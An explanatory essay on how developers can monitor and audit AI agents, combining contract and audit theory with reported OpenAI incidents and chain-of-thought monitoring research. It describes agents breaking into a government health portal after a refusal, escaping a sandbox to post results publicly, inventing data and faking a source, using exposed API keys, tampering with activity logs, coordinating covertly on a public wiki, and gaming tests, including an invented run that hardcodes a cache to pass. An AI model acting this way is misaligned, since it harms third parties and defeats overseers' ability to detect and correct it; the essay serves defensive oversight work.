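| 1 | 40% | 73% | 50% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 98.1% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 99.4% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

With three signals, the rule catches most deviating agents but also restricts 87.5 percent of honest agents. Liu's condition for deterrence leaves out what an honest agent expects to lose. An honest agent expects to lose more than an agent in deviation 1, so a heavier penalty would make that deviation more attractive. Treating signal 2 as the alarm would move the problem to deviation 2, because three signals would then restrict 94 percent of agents in deviation 1 but only 61 percent in deviation 2, and would still restrict 87.5 percent of honest agents.

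The problem is that the developer reacts to a single alarm. If the developer restricts an agent only when all three signals agree, it restricts 28 percent of agents using deviation 1, 41 percent of those using deviation 2 and 25 percent of honest agents, so honest agents are at least restricted less often. With 100 signals, the developer could restrict agents that give signal 1 at most 44 times or at least 62 times. This would restrict about 82 percent of agents using deviation 1, over 99 percent of those using deviation 2 and about 15 percent of honest agents. These figures assume that the signals are independent. If a monitor misclassifies one kind of harmless command, it will do so in every run, and a hundred signals may provide little more evidence than a few.

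### Accepting most reports and checking some

Collecting a signal on every run is often unnecessary. Holmström points out that a principal can save money by paying for a signal only after a bad outcome, or only at random, and that such a signal is still informative.

Robert Townsend developed the first idea in 1979 in his model of costly state verification. A borrower knows his own income and reports it to a lender, who can find out the truth at a cost. If the lender has to fix in advance which reports she will verify, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender inspects only if he claims that he can't pay it. A borrower who pays has nothing to gain from lying about the rest of his income, because he would owe the same sum anyway.

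Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that a lender, insurer or tax authority can usually do better by auditing at random than by always auditing certain kinds of report, because a high enough chance of an audit makes lying unprofitable. In their model, the best scheme also rewards people who are audited and found to have told the truth.

An agent's closing message is a report of this kind. The developer can accept it by default and audit messages that would benefit the agent if they were false. The equivalent for a lender is a borrower's occasional claim of hardship. A coding agent would benefit from falsely claiming that the tests pass, but most honest runs also end with that claim. Checking it every time would mean auditing almost every run, so random auditing matters more for AI agents than for borrowers. Some rarer claims may justify a check every time, such as a claim that the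 agent deleted a test because the test was wrong.

A reward for confirmed honesty can reduce the number of audits needed. If a false report gains the agent 10 points and the penalty is 40, accurate audits have to cover 25 percent of runs. If the agent also receives a bonus of 10 points for each honest run that an audit confirms, a dishonest agent that is audited loses 50 points in penalty and missed bonus, so auditing 20 percent of runs is enough. In training, adding such a bonus only requires changing a number. However, these models assume that an audit reveals the truth and that the principal keeps to the announced rate.

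### Lower penalties for admitting a violation

An agent's own admission is potentially the cheapest evidence. In a 1994 study of self-reporting in law enforcement, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell described a scheme in which an offender who admits a violation pays a penalty equal to, or just below, what he would pay on average if he kept quiet. He then has a reason to admit it, and the lower penalty deters him as much as the risk of a higher penalty if caught. The authorities don't need to spend money finding offenders who come forward.

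Suppose a developer audits 10 percent of runs and the penalty for a violation is 100 points. If audits are accurate, a violator expects to lose 10 points, so it does better to admit the violation if the penalty for admitting is slightly less than 10. With a recall of 60 percent, the expected loss is only 6 points, and the penalty for admitting has to be below that. But it should stay above 0.5 points, because with a false-positive rate of 5 percent, an innocent agent expects to lose that much and will admit to things it didn't do if the penalty for admitting is lower.

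Admissions may save few audits. If 100 of 1,000 runs contain violations and all 100 agents admit them, the developer has to audit 10 percent of the other 900 runs, which is 90 audits instead of 100. If deterrence already prevents every violation, admissions save none. The larger benefit is learning about more violations. Random audits would have found about 10 of the 100, while admissions reveal all of them, so the developer can repair the damage.

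OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a related method for AI models, with one major difference. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession. In this structured report, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a violation doesn't lower that reward. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026), Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI compare this to a tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward and also keep what it gained from the violation.

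Under Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, such generous terms would remove deterrence, since an offender could always break the rule and then admit it without penalty. OpenAI accepts this and says confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. If the developer later used confessions to lower the reward for the model's answers, the model would have a reason to stop confessing.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. Averaged over the tests, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then didn't confess was 4.4 percent. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, not of violations, so it doesn't give the recall, which is the share of violations that the model confessed to. The recall would be 91 percent if the model had misbehaved in half of all cases, and 78 percent if it had misbehaved in a fifth.

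The more surprising result came from an experiment in which the judge, a weaker model than the one being trained, was bad at counting. The model had to write text in which each sentence had a set number of words, and it learned to write the required number after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words. The judge gave it higher scores while its true accuracy fell. The same judge also scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model confessed to nearly all of its failures.

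Barak and colleagues explain this by the relative difficulty of the two tasks. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming problem has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50 percent chance. Training then favours the trick. But in the confession, the model can point to what it did, and the judge can easily confirm it. If an honest confession convinces the judge more than half the time, it beats a lie that works half the time. This argument is strongest when the model admits something. A false claim that nothing went wrong may be as hard to check as the original work, so a model that could predict which denials would succeed might have less reason to be honest.

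By the informativeness principle, a confession is worth having if it provides information that the transcript doesn't. Barak and colleagues suggest that it may, because the confessing model still has access to the internal computations behind its answer, while an outside monitor can read only text. They haven't yet tested whether this access helps. In a first comparison, monitors that read confessions often did worse than monitors that read the chain of thought, though in some cases confessions improved detection. Many of these tests asked whether a hint had influenced the answer, which is not what confessions are for. OpenAI found that confessions also work when the model answers without any chain of thought.

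Most missed violations occurred because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. A confession may also omit problems that nobody thought to ask about, whereas a chain of thought can reveal them. On one test for deliberate underperformance, the later training seemed to make confessions worse. The model generally admitted that its answers were wrong but didn't say why it had given them. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, done with little computing power.

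Outside OpenAI, *Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) trained models to report their own hidden objectives. Questioning these models then detected hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect. Models without this training lied under the same questioning, and the score was 0.

### Tests that an agent can't tell from real work

A developer can also create evidence by giving an agent a test. If a misaligned agent knows that it is in a test, it will behave as an aligned one would, so passing has a likelihood ratio of 1. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies what happens when the agent can't tell. In its model, a developer runs copies of the agent through a series of tests that look exactly like the real task. The agent knows the rules but doesn't remember earlier rounds, so it never knows whether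 it is in a test or doing the real task.

In the model, the agent chooses between a good action and a bad one. An aligned agent prefers the good action. A misaligned agent gains *R* from taking the bad action in the real task, loses 1 from taking the good action there, and gets 0 if the developer never deploys it. Actions in tests have no direct payoff. The developer deploys the agent only if it takes the good action in all *N* tests.

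If a misaligned agent always took the good action, it would win deployment but never get what it wants. If it always took the bad one, it would fail the first test. Its best choice is to randomise. When it takes the good action with probability γ, it expects to gain γ^*N*[(1 − γ)*R* − γ], which is greatest at

γ = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1).

With *R* = 4, a misaligned agent would do the following:

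| Tests | Takes the good action each time | Passes every test | Passes, then takes the bad action at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| 3 | 60% | 22% | 9% |
| 10 | 73% | 4% | 1% |

With more tests, the agent behaves better in each one, because any given round is more likely to be a test. But it also has more chances to fail, and this effect is stronger, so the agent is more likely to fail at least one test. Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect. There is also a disciplining effect, because an agent that passes can't tell that it has been deployed and keeps taking the good action most of the time.

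Discipline alone is sometimes enough. Suppose the developer gains as much from a good action as it loses from a bad one. It could then announce that it will deploy any agent that takes the good action in just under 80 percent of a large number of tests. With *R* = 4, a misaligned agent would comply, because it would still gain slightly from deployment. The developer would gain too, since good actions would outnumber bad ones about four to one. This works only if the developer can commit to the rule in advance, which screening doesn't require.

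The agent's lack of memory also matters. If the agent remembered earlier rounds, the developer could still keep it unsure whether a round was a test by randomising the number of tests, but only if the developer committed to the random plan. Without that commitment, tests would be useless. The agent would know that any round after the last possible test must be real and would take the bad action there. The developer would anticipate this and so learn nothing from the agent's good behaviour up to that point.

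The assumption that tests look exactly like real work is strong, and current models sometimes recognise tests. Chen and colleagues show that screening still works when an agent has partial clues about whether it is being tested, provided that every clue it might see at work also sometimes appears in tests. Given enough tests, a misaligned agent still reveals its misalignment. The method fails if a clue appears only at work, such as a real customer's payment going through.

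The model leaves out other difficulties. It assumes that the developer recognises every bad action in a test, but real audits miss some. It includes only one real task, whereas a deployed agent may carry out thousands, so tests would be a small share of its work. It also assumes that the agent weighs its chances correctly. Uncertainty won't deter an agent that misbehaves through incompetence, although tests may still expose it.

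### When more observation does harm

In Holmström's model, a principal can always ignore a signal, so having one more can't hurt. But Andrea Prat's 2005 paper *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* shows that when an agent wants to appear competent, seeing the results of the agent's decisions helps the principal, while seeing the decisions themselves can make her worse off.

Suppose the usual repair is right for 80 percent of faults and an unusual repair is right for the rest. Half of all agents are experts who always identify the fault correctly. The other half are right 70 percent of the time, and no agent knows which kind it is. An agent that sees signs of an unusual fault is right 59 percent of the time, so the principal would want it to choose the unusual repair. But experts would choose that repair in 20 percent of cases and other agents in 38 percent, because the others sometimes mistake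 common faults for unusual ones. A principal who sees only the choice would therefore lower her estimate of the probability that the agent is an expert from 50 to 34 percent.

An agent that cares about the principal's estimate of its competence will always choose the usual repair. It will be right 80 percent of the time instead of 85, and because every agent makes the same choice, the principal no longer learns anything about which agents are competent. If she saw only whether the repair worked, the agent would do best to follow its evidence.

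The same could happen to an AI agent if its developer trains it on ratings of how sensible each step looks before anyone knows the result. Training would favour conventional steps even if the agent didn't care about its reputation. Prat's argument is about judgement, however, and is weaker when the action itself is forbidden. If an agent reads private files without permission, a good result doesn't make that acceptable, and the developer can't detect it from results alone.

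A signal may also change its meaning once the developer rewards it. Holmström cites the American bank Wells Fargo, where sales bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. He concludes that firms should typically avoid strong financial incentives, and sometimes shouldn't pay for measured performance at all. OpenAI's experiment with the poor judge showed the same pattern in a model. The number after each sentence stopped being evidence of the sentence's length once training rewarded the number.

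The informativeness principle doesn't cover this case because it assumes a fixed relation between the agent's conduct and the evidence. If training can change the evidence without changing the conduct, the likelihood ratios the developer measured beforehand no longer apply. The network monitor in the first example might begin with a ratio of about 4 and end close to 1, while its output looked the same. A developer can limit the problem by using some signals only to choose runs for audit and never as a training reward. It also has to measure the ratios again after further training, on runs where it knows from other evidence what the agent did.

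## Setting the limits of an agent's authority and checking its actions

To calculate a monitor's recall, false-positive rate or likelihood ratios, a developer needs to know which runs were bad, and often nobody has decided in advance what counts as bad. Chetan Arora of Monash University uses the term delegated-autonomy boundary for the point at which an agent exceeds its authority. He told The Indian Express that a monitoring system can be only as good as the boundary it checks against, and that organisations are deploying agents without clearly specifying one. Without a clear boundary, two reviewers could read the same transcript and disagree about whether anything went wrong.

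### Writing the boundary down

A boundary should cover the systems an agent may use, the data it may read or change, what it may spend, whom it may contact, and what it should do when a system refuses it access. For an agent that collects public figures on medical spending, the limits might look like this:

| Subject | Limit | What a monitor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Public web pages and one working folder | Other connections; any change to an outside website |
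| Data | Published statistics, no personal records | Files that the agent opens or downloads |
| Spending | $20 per purchase, $100 per run | Each payment and the running total |
| Communication | Only with the person who set the task | Emails, posts and uploads |
| Refused access | Find another public source, or stop and ask | What the agent does after a refusal |

The rule on refusals matters more as agents become more persistent. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but a model it built for long tasks often kept trying.

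The boundary must also specify which instructions take priority. In an internal test, OpenAI had the same model work on a public benchmark that involves training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's own instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour finding a way out of its closed environment and then posting its results on GitHub. If the boundary ranks the developer's instructions above anything the agent reads during a task, a monitor can treat such an upload as a violation without weighing the two sets of instructions against each other.

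Limits on an agent's authority can also go out of date. Arora warns that an agent may gain access to more tools and systems over time without anyone reassessing whether its original task still justifies them. No single change stands out, so the developer has to review permissions on a schedule instead of waiting for an alert.

Some actions are acceptable only after a person approves them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes training models to follow a company-wide confirmation policy for high-risk actions, along with a policy that outside developers can adjust. In tests of compliance with these policies, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the release's three models, scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for other confirmations. If the first score means the model handled 98 percent of cases correctly, an agent making 1,000 similar payments would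 handle about 20 incorrectly. A spending limit in the payment system itself is therefore still necessary.

### Classes of misbehaviour

In a post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI lists several kinds of failure that it tests for. Four of them concern what agents do, and a fifth covers any other breach of the company's published rules for model behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* and The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describe the cases behind most of these examples:

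| Class | What OpenAI tests for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Circumventing restrictions | Bypassing an explicit denial, or attacking systems outside the task | An agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal |
| Misleading users | Concealing or misrepresenting an obstacle | A model that couldn't retrieve a company's earnings figures invented them and named the requested source |
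| Improper actions | Destroying data, exposing sensitive data or exceeding permissions | During the same job, the model found exposed API keys, which work like passwords between programs, and used them without authorisation |
| Unauthorised coordination | Carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents | A group of agents had to use only local files, but one put the files on the public internet and sent the others a link |

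The earnings job appears twice because one run can belong to several classes, so a developer should count runs and violations separately. The file-sharing case fits its class only loosely, because OpenAI's test concerns agents that obey unauthorised requests, and this agent broke the rule on its own initiative to help the group.

Some improper actions are accidents, such as overwriting a user's work. In a test of whether an agent preserves a user's changes that are in its way, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, slightly below the 0.88 of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. When the agent also had to complete the task correctly, both scored 0.44. OpenAI says that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions such as unauthorised transactions.

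### How serious a violation is

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, introduced a process for deciding which incidents to make public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks: OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case needs little further investigation, within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, and on no fixed timetable if it is complex. The tracks reflect how much investigation an incident needs rather than how much harm it caused, and a harmful incident, such as an agent deleting a customer's database, could need very little.

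A severity scale has to account for failed attempts. When OpenAI tested a new monitor on its long-running model, the company rated all the misaligned actions that the monitor missed as low-severity. In one, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a shared computing system, but the command timed out. In another, it explored its user's other machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, objects that these incidents still look bad, and that only the timeout limited the damage in the first. He also argues that a model that looks for a way out of its sandbox and fails has already done something seriously wrong.

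His objection is a good reason to rate each violation twice, once for what happened and once for what would have happened if the attempt had succeeded. A simple scale could have four levels:

| Level | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays within the task's own files and is easy to undo | Routine review |
| 2 | Affects colleagues' work, or gives the user false information | A person investigates the same day |
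| 3 | Reaches outside the company, or nobody can undo it | Stop the run and tell those affected |
| 4 | Could seriously harm people or essential services | Stop all similar runs |

The command that timed out would get no rating for its actual effect but level 2 for its potential effect. The GitHub upload would get level 3 for both. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but several participants in the benchmark had already seen the technique and used it in a series of record entries.

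### Judging conduct or intent

One agent at OpenAI turned off security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering monitoring notifications. A rule against changing security alerts can be enforced without judging the agent's intent. A monitor that flagged only deliberate sabotage would have had to make that judgement, and might have let this pass as an honest mistake.

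Intent is hard to establish partly because people disagree about whether the word applies to AI systems. After an earlier incident, Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, told the Science Media Centre that he would be careful about saying an AI system had "gone rogue", since this suggests a mind or motive of its own. Developers can sometimes tell from the record what an agent knew. For example, OpenAI's long-running model once stated, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was working around a safeguard. But a developer can't conclude that an agent acted innocently just because it made no such statement.

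The right remedy depends on why the agent violates its instructions. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. Mowshowitz finds it hard to believe that the model had forgotten it wasn't supposed to leave its sandbox. He thinks its goal overrode its instructions, in which case a better memory would help only somewhat. A developer could test these explanations by repeating the relevant instruction shortly before violations usually occur. If forgetting is the cause, violations should drop sharply.

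An agent's conduct is a better basis for monitoring alerts than evidence of its intent, which the developer can examine during the investigation. Alerts will therefore include honest mistakes. Most of those need repair anyway, but a developer that uses alerts directly as training penalties would treat misunderstandings and deliberate violations alike.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

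According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal blocked the agent from some information, and the agent found a way around the block. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as relatively minor.

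| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

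OpenAI found the incident in a review it began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, which covered billions of past evaluation and training runs. Australia's systems hadn't detected the breach either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why. Records of the agent's actions were therefore available for weeks before anyone at OpenAI acted on them.

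Arora proposes flagging any agent that is refused and then tries another way. This rule would have caught the agent in this case, but it would also flag a lot of honest work, since a researcher who can't open one report will naturally look for another copy. Marles said the agent's contact with three other Australian websites, including the institute's, appeared entirely normal and that the agent had accessed only public information.

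A narrower rule would flag an agent that keeps seeking non-public material after a refusal, or that sends an unusual request to the site that refused it. The boundary set out earlier bars the agent from changing an outside website, so the test file would also have raised an alert. A list of permitted sites would not have helped, because the portal publishes the statistics the agent needed. The best time to pause the agent was probably after its failed attempt at the institute, when it had shown that it was looking for non-public data but hadn't yet broken into anything.

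### One action, one run, many runs

The spending limits in the example boundary show why a developer needs to check at several levels. An agent that makes 30 purchases of $10 in one run stays within the $20 limit per purchase but spends $300, which exceeds the $100 limit per run. Ten agents can each spend $90 without breaking either limit, but together they spend $900. A monitor has to total the spending within each run to catch the first problem and across all runs to catch the second.

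Checking each tool call lets a monitor block harmful actions, but its errors accumulate over a long run. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless call in 1,000, and its errors are independent, a run of 2,000 harmless calls has an 86 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A developer can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but then it will miss the slow, persistent attempts that Arora considers especially easy to overlook. OpenAI notes that blocking an action also limits what the company can learn about how the agent would have behaved without the block.

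OpenAI began checking whole trajectories because a long-running model misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that its tests before deployment hadn't covered. The company paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the trajectory as it develops. If the agent seems to be bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false.

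To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor and the other new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, although the company didn't publish the share they caught. The replays weren't exact, because the model doesn't always act the same way and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct every environment perfectly. The company then restored limited access, and said several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

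This is encouraging evidence about known problems but weaker evidence about new ones, since OpenAI developed the safeguards in response to those same incidents. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the account. He also points out that the company didn't explain why the previous system caught the misbehaviour only afterwards, and argues that the new one mostly catches attempts without removing the model's tendency to make them. Another practical weakness is that the user who judges the alert also wants the job finished.

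### What only a group-level review shows

In September 2026, researchers reported that AI agents had been using DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers, as a message board. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks from self-identified OpenAI agents using 3,700 names. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) puts the total at roughly 17,000 posts and reports that OpenAI acknowledged the episode. The agents shared answers to a test, among other things.

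That is about five messages per name, though one agent may have used several names. A monitor reading a single run might have seen an agent edit an obscure web page a few times, which would break a rule against posting online but look minor. The transcript could also show the agent reading a test answer on the wiki, but not which other agent had posted it or how many others had used it. Anyone counting edits across all runs would have seen that the activity was much more unusual, because the wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade.

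A developer can look for this by counting how many separate runs write to each outside site and comparing that count with the site's normal number. This works well for a dormant wiki but less well for a busy one. In another case that OpenAI disclosed, models used a software repository as a message board. Because agents may have good reasons to write to repositories every day, the monitor would also have to compare what they wrote there, for example by looking for the same unusual text in unrelated runs.

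Group-level review can also show changes over time. OpenAI tracks the number of misalignment flags during training, which helps it decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. It also uses automated systems to look for unsafe patterns across conversations with its public models.

Severity ratings should also reflect what runs do as a group. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the wiki activity because it didn't amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. That is a reasonable description of one post, but if thousands of runs break the same limit and exchange answers, the developer has lost control of a whole evaluation and can't trust its scores.

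Some of the best evidence about a group of agents may be outside the developer's systems. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding more sites where agents had gathered. Arora expects this problem to get harder when agents from different companies interact, because each company will hold only part of the record.

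### What telemetry adds

The wiki's edit history was useful because it preserved what the agents had written even after the pages were gone. Telemetry can serve the same purpose inside a developer's own systems because the agent doesn't write it. A transcript usually contains a lot of text the agent wrote, including its closing message and any progress summaries it writes to continue a long job, and these can be wrong. OpenAI found 27 instances in which an unreleased model had edited such summaries.

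Telemetry lets the developer compare an agent's claims with independent records:

| The agent's claim | What the telemetry can show |
|---|---|
| All the tests pass | Whether the tests ran after the last edit, and whether they reported an error |
| These figures come from the requested source | Whether that source ever returned any data |
| This web page supports the answer | Whether the agent uploaded the page itself |
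| I used only local files | Whether any data left the machine |

The third row comes from a real case. A user asked OpenAI's model about the sizes of lakes, and the model worked out an answer with a short program. When the user asked for a source, the model uploaded a file to the internet and cited it without saying where it came from. Someone who followed the link would have found a page that agreed with the answer, but a network log would have shown that the model uploaded the file just before citing it.

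These records are trustworthy only if the agent can't change them. Arora says roughly one in five of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack tried to tamper with their activity records. The records should therefore go to a separate system where the agent has no permission to edit or delete anything.

### What action records cannot show

An agent can get its work wrong while taking only permitted actions. For example, the agent researching medical spending might download the right tables but divide by the wrong year's population. Its connections, files and commands would be the same as in a correct run, except for one number in a calculation. Telemetry can show that an agent never obtained the data it cites, but to find an error like this one, someone has to repeat the calculation or compare the result with another source.

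Arora also warns about agents that use an authorised tool for an unintended purpose. An agent with permission to send progress reports by email could include confidential figures in one of them. The email log would show an ordinary message to an approved address, so detecting the disclosure would require reading the message and identifying which figures were confidential.

Harm may also build up through steps that are each reasonable. For example, an agent that manages access to shared folders might, over 40 separate jobs, give 40 people access to a folder that later holds payroll files. Each person would have a good reason to ask, and no single run would contain a violation. The developer would learn more from checking the current state of the system than from rereading the agent's actions. A monthly comparison of who can open the folder with who should be able to would reveal the problem,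 regardless of which agent caused it or how long it took to develop.

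## Reading the agent's written reasoning

An agent's chain of thought can show why it made a choice when its actions don't. The agent that divided by the wrong year's population might have written, "The latest figures aren't out, so I'll use the old ones and leave that out of the report." A monitor that read this would have grounds to raise an alert, even though the agent used only permitted files and connections. AEI's *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it became the first leading developer to say explicitly that it monitors reasoning in production.

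### How a chain-of-thought monitor works

The monitor is usually a general-purpose language model with a prompt written for the job. It receives the user's task, the agent's reasoning, and often the tool calls and their results. In a prompt that METR published, the monitor has to decide whether the agent pursued a different task from the one it was given, or an extra task alongside it. The prompt lists examples, such as code unrelated to the assignment, and makes exceptions for refusals and for anything the assigned task requires, even hacking. Because the transcript may be very long, the question appears both before and after it. The monitor writes a short review and ends with its estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the agent strayed.

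The developer then needs a threshold above which a score becomes an alert. METR had each agent do innocent tasks and set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5 percent of those runs. For one pairing of agent and monitor, the threshold was 0.12, so the monitor flagged some runs it had rated as probably innocent. The scores can therefore be useful for ranking runs even if they shouldn't be taken literally as probabilities. A threshold that suits one pairing may not suit another, so the developer has to set it again when either model changes.

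In the invented run below, an agent has to speed up the production of a company's sales report. The report takes 40 seconds to produce, and a test requires it to take less than five.

| Chain of thought | Action |
|---|---|
| "I need to see what makes it slow." | Opens the program and the test |
| "The sorting code is the problem, and rewriting it would be hard. The test only ever uses the March file." | Searches for the code that loads the file |
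| "If I store the March totals, the test will pass. Other months will stay slow, but nobody will notice today." | Adds a cache containing the March totals |
| "Two seconds. Done." | Runs the test, which passes |
| "I'll describe it as caching." | Reports that caching has made the report faster |

Adding a cache, which stores results for reuse, is a standard way to speed up a program. An action-only monitor might detect that this cache holds only March, but a legitimate cache could look the same after a single test run. That monitor might give the agent's run a score of 0.1, while one that also read the reasoning might give it 0.9, so with a threshold of 0.3 only the second would raise an alert. Many honest agents would add a cache, but very few would write that other months will stay slow, so that sentence has a much higher likelihood ratio than the edit. The reviewer can also use the sentence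 to check the alert by running the report for April.

### What happened when OpenAI penalised the reasoning

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes the experiment behind much of the current practice. The researchers used GPT-4o, with a simple prompt, to monitor a reasoning model during training. In each task, the reasoning model received a partly written program and had to make all the program's tests pass.

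The model often stated its plans openly in its reasoning, even writing "Let's hack." The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes a case where the model had to work around a data-analysis library. It created an empty imitation of the library and replaced 19 project files with copies that didn't work until the tests passed. Twice during training, the model found a trick that worked in nearly all its practice environments, and the researchers had to repair the environments by hand.

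OpenAI compared a monitor that saw only the model's actions with one that also saw its reasoning. The monitor that saw the reasoning was far more effective and missed almost nothing that the other caught. OpenAI expects the difference to grow as agents take on more complex work, because a deliberate bug in 10,000 lines of new code is hard to find by reading the code alone.

The researchers then lowered the model's reward whenever a monitor objected to its reasoning. The model cheated less often than before and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor could detect almost none of the cheating that remained. Some invented figures show why OpenAI considered this a bad exchange:

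| Training | Runs | Runs with cheating | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty on reasoning | 1,000 | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Penalty on reasoning | 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 95 |

Cheating falls by half, but the number of undetected cases rises almost fivefold. A developer that looked only at the alerts would think cheating had nearly stopped.

To isolate the effect of the penalty, OpenAI let this monitor see only the model's reasoning. The penalty made that reasoning a poor guide to cheating, but a monitor that also read the model's actions would probably have caught some of the cheating. In the example OpenAI published, the model's final edit removed the check from a test, which anyone reading the code could see.

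### Which signals may enter training

OpenAI advises developers of the most capable reasoning models against applying strong training pressure to the chain of thought. A developer can still use the reasoning to discover a problem, then fix whatever rewarded the bad behaviour. In the sales example, the developer would add April and May to the test, so that only a real improvement passes. Training on the better test affects what the agent does without directly penalising what it writes.

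The choice of which runs to audit can still put some training pressure on the agent's reasoning. If the developer audits a run because of its reasoning and then penalises the misbehaviour it finds, an agent that writes down its plan will lose reward more often than one that does the same thing without writing it down. Audits of randomly chosen runs don't have this effect, so they are a safer source of training penalties.

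The rule has several drawbacks. The developer gives up a method that reduced cheating, and OpenAI found that light pressure on the reasoning can produce more capable and better-aligned models. The company still advises extreme caution because it is hard to tell when a model has begun to hide its intent. Repairing tests takes more work than penalising a sentence in the reasoning. Reasoning that nobody has trained to be presentable may also break the rules for what customers can see, so OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarise or clean it up for them while the monitor reads the original.

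### Reasoning graded by accident

Developers have accidentally broken this rule. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of the AI graders that help set rewards had been able to read the chain of thought during the training of several models. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, where these graders scored 1.5 percent of the runs. OpenAI said its analyses showed no clear reduction in monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It also said its policy of avoiding such grading hadn't changed.

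OpenAI had found the problem by building a program that detects this kind of grading and running it on past training. It gave a draft of its analysis to Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, which published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI's analysis relies on two findings. Graders with access to the reasoning gave much the same rewards as graders without it, and the models' scores on monitorability tests stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found its score unaffected, but it didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

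Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused him. The rest remains because the measurements are insensitive. Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3 percent of the time just because their prompts differ slightly. A comparison with that much noise can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1 percent of the rewards.

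The review gives an example of damage that neither finding would reveal. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1 percent of the affected runs, and the grader lowered the reward only in those. The model might stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so its monitorability score wouldn't change. The penalised runs would be 0.1 percent of 1.5 percent of the total, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Redwood Research thinks the training may have involved ten trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. If so, even that small a share of the runs would contain about 150 million tokens.

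The reviewer put the chance that the grading had suppressed signs of this kind at about 3 percent. He thought that even then, the model's reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do damage. Losing early evidence that the model had bad goals would be the greater problem. OpenAI also ran several experiments that put training pressure on reasoning, and found little change in the properties it tested. In all but one, the pressure affected more samples than it did in training any released model. But Redwood Research notes that rare admissions may respond to pressure differently from those properties.

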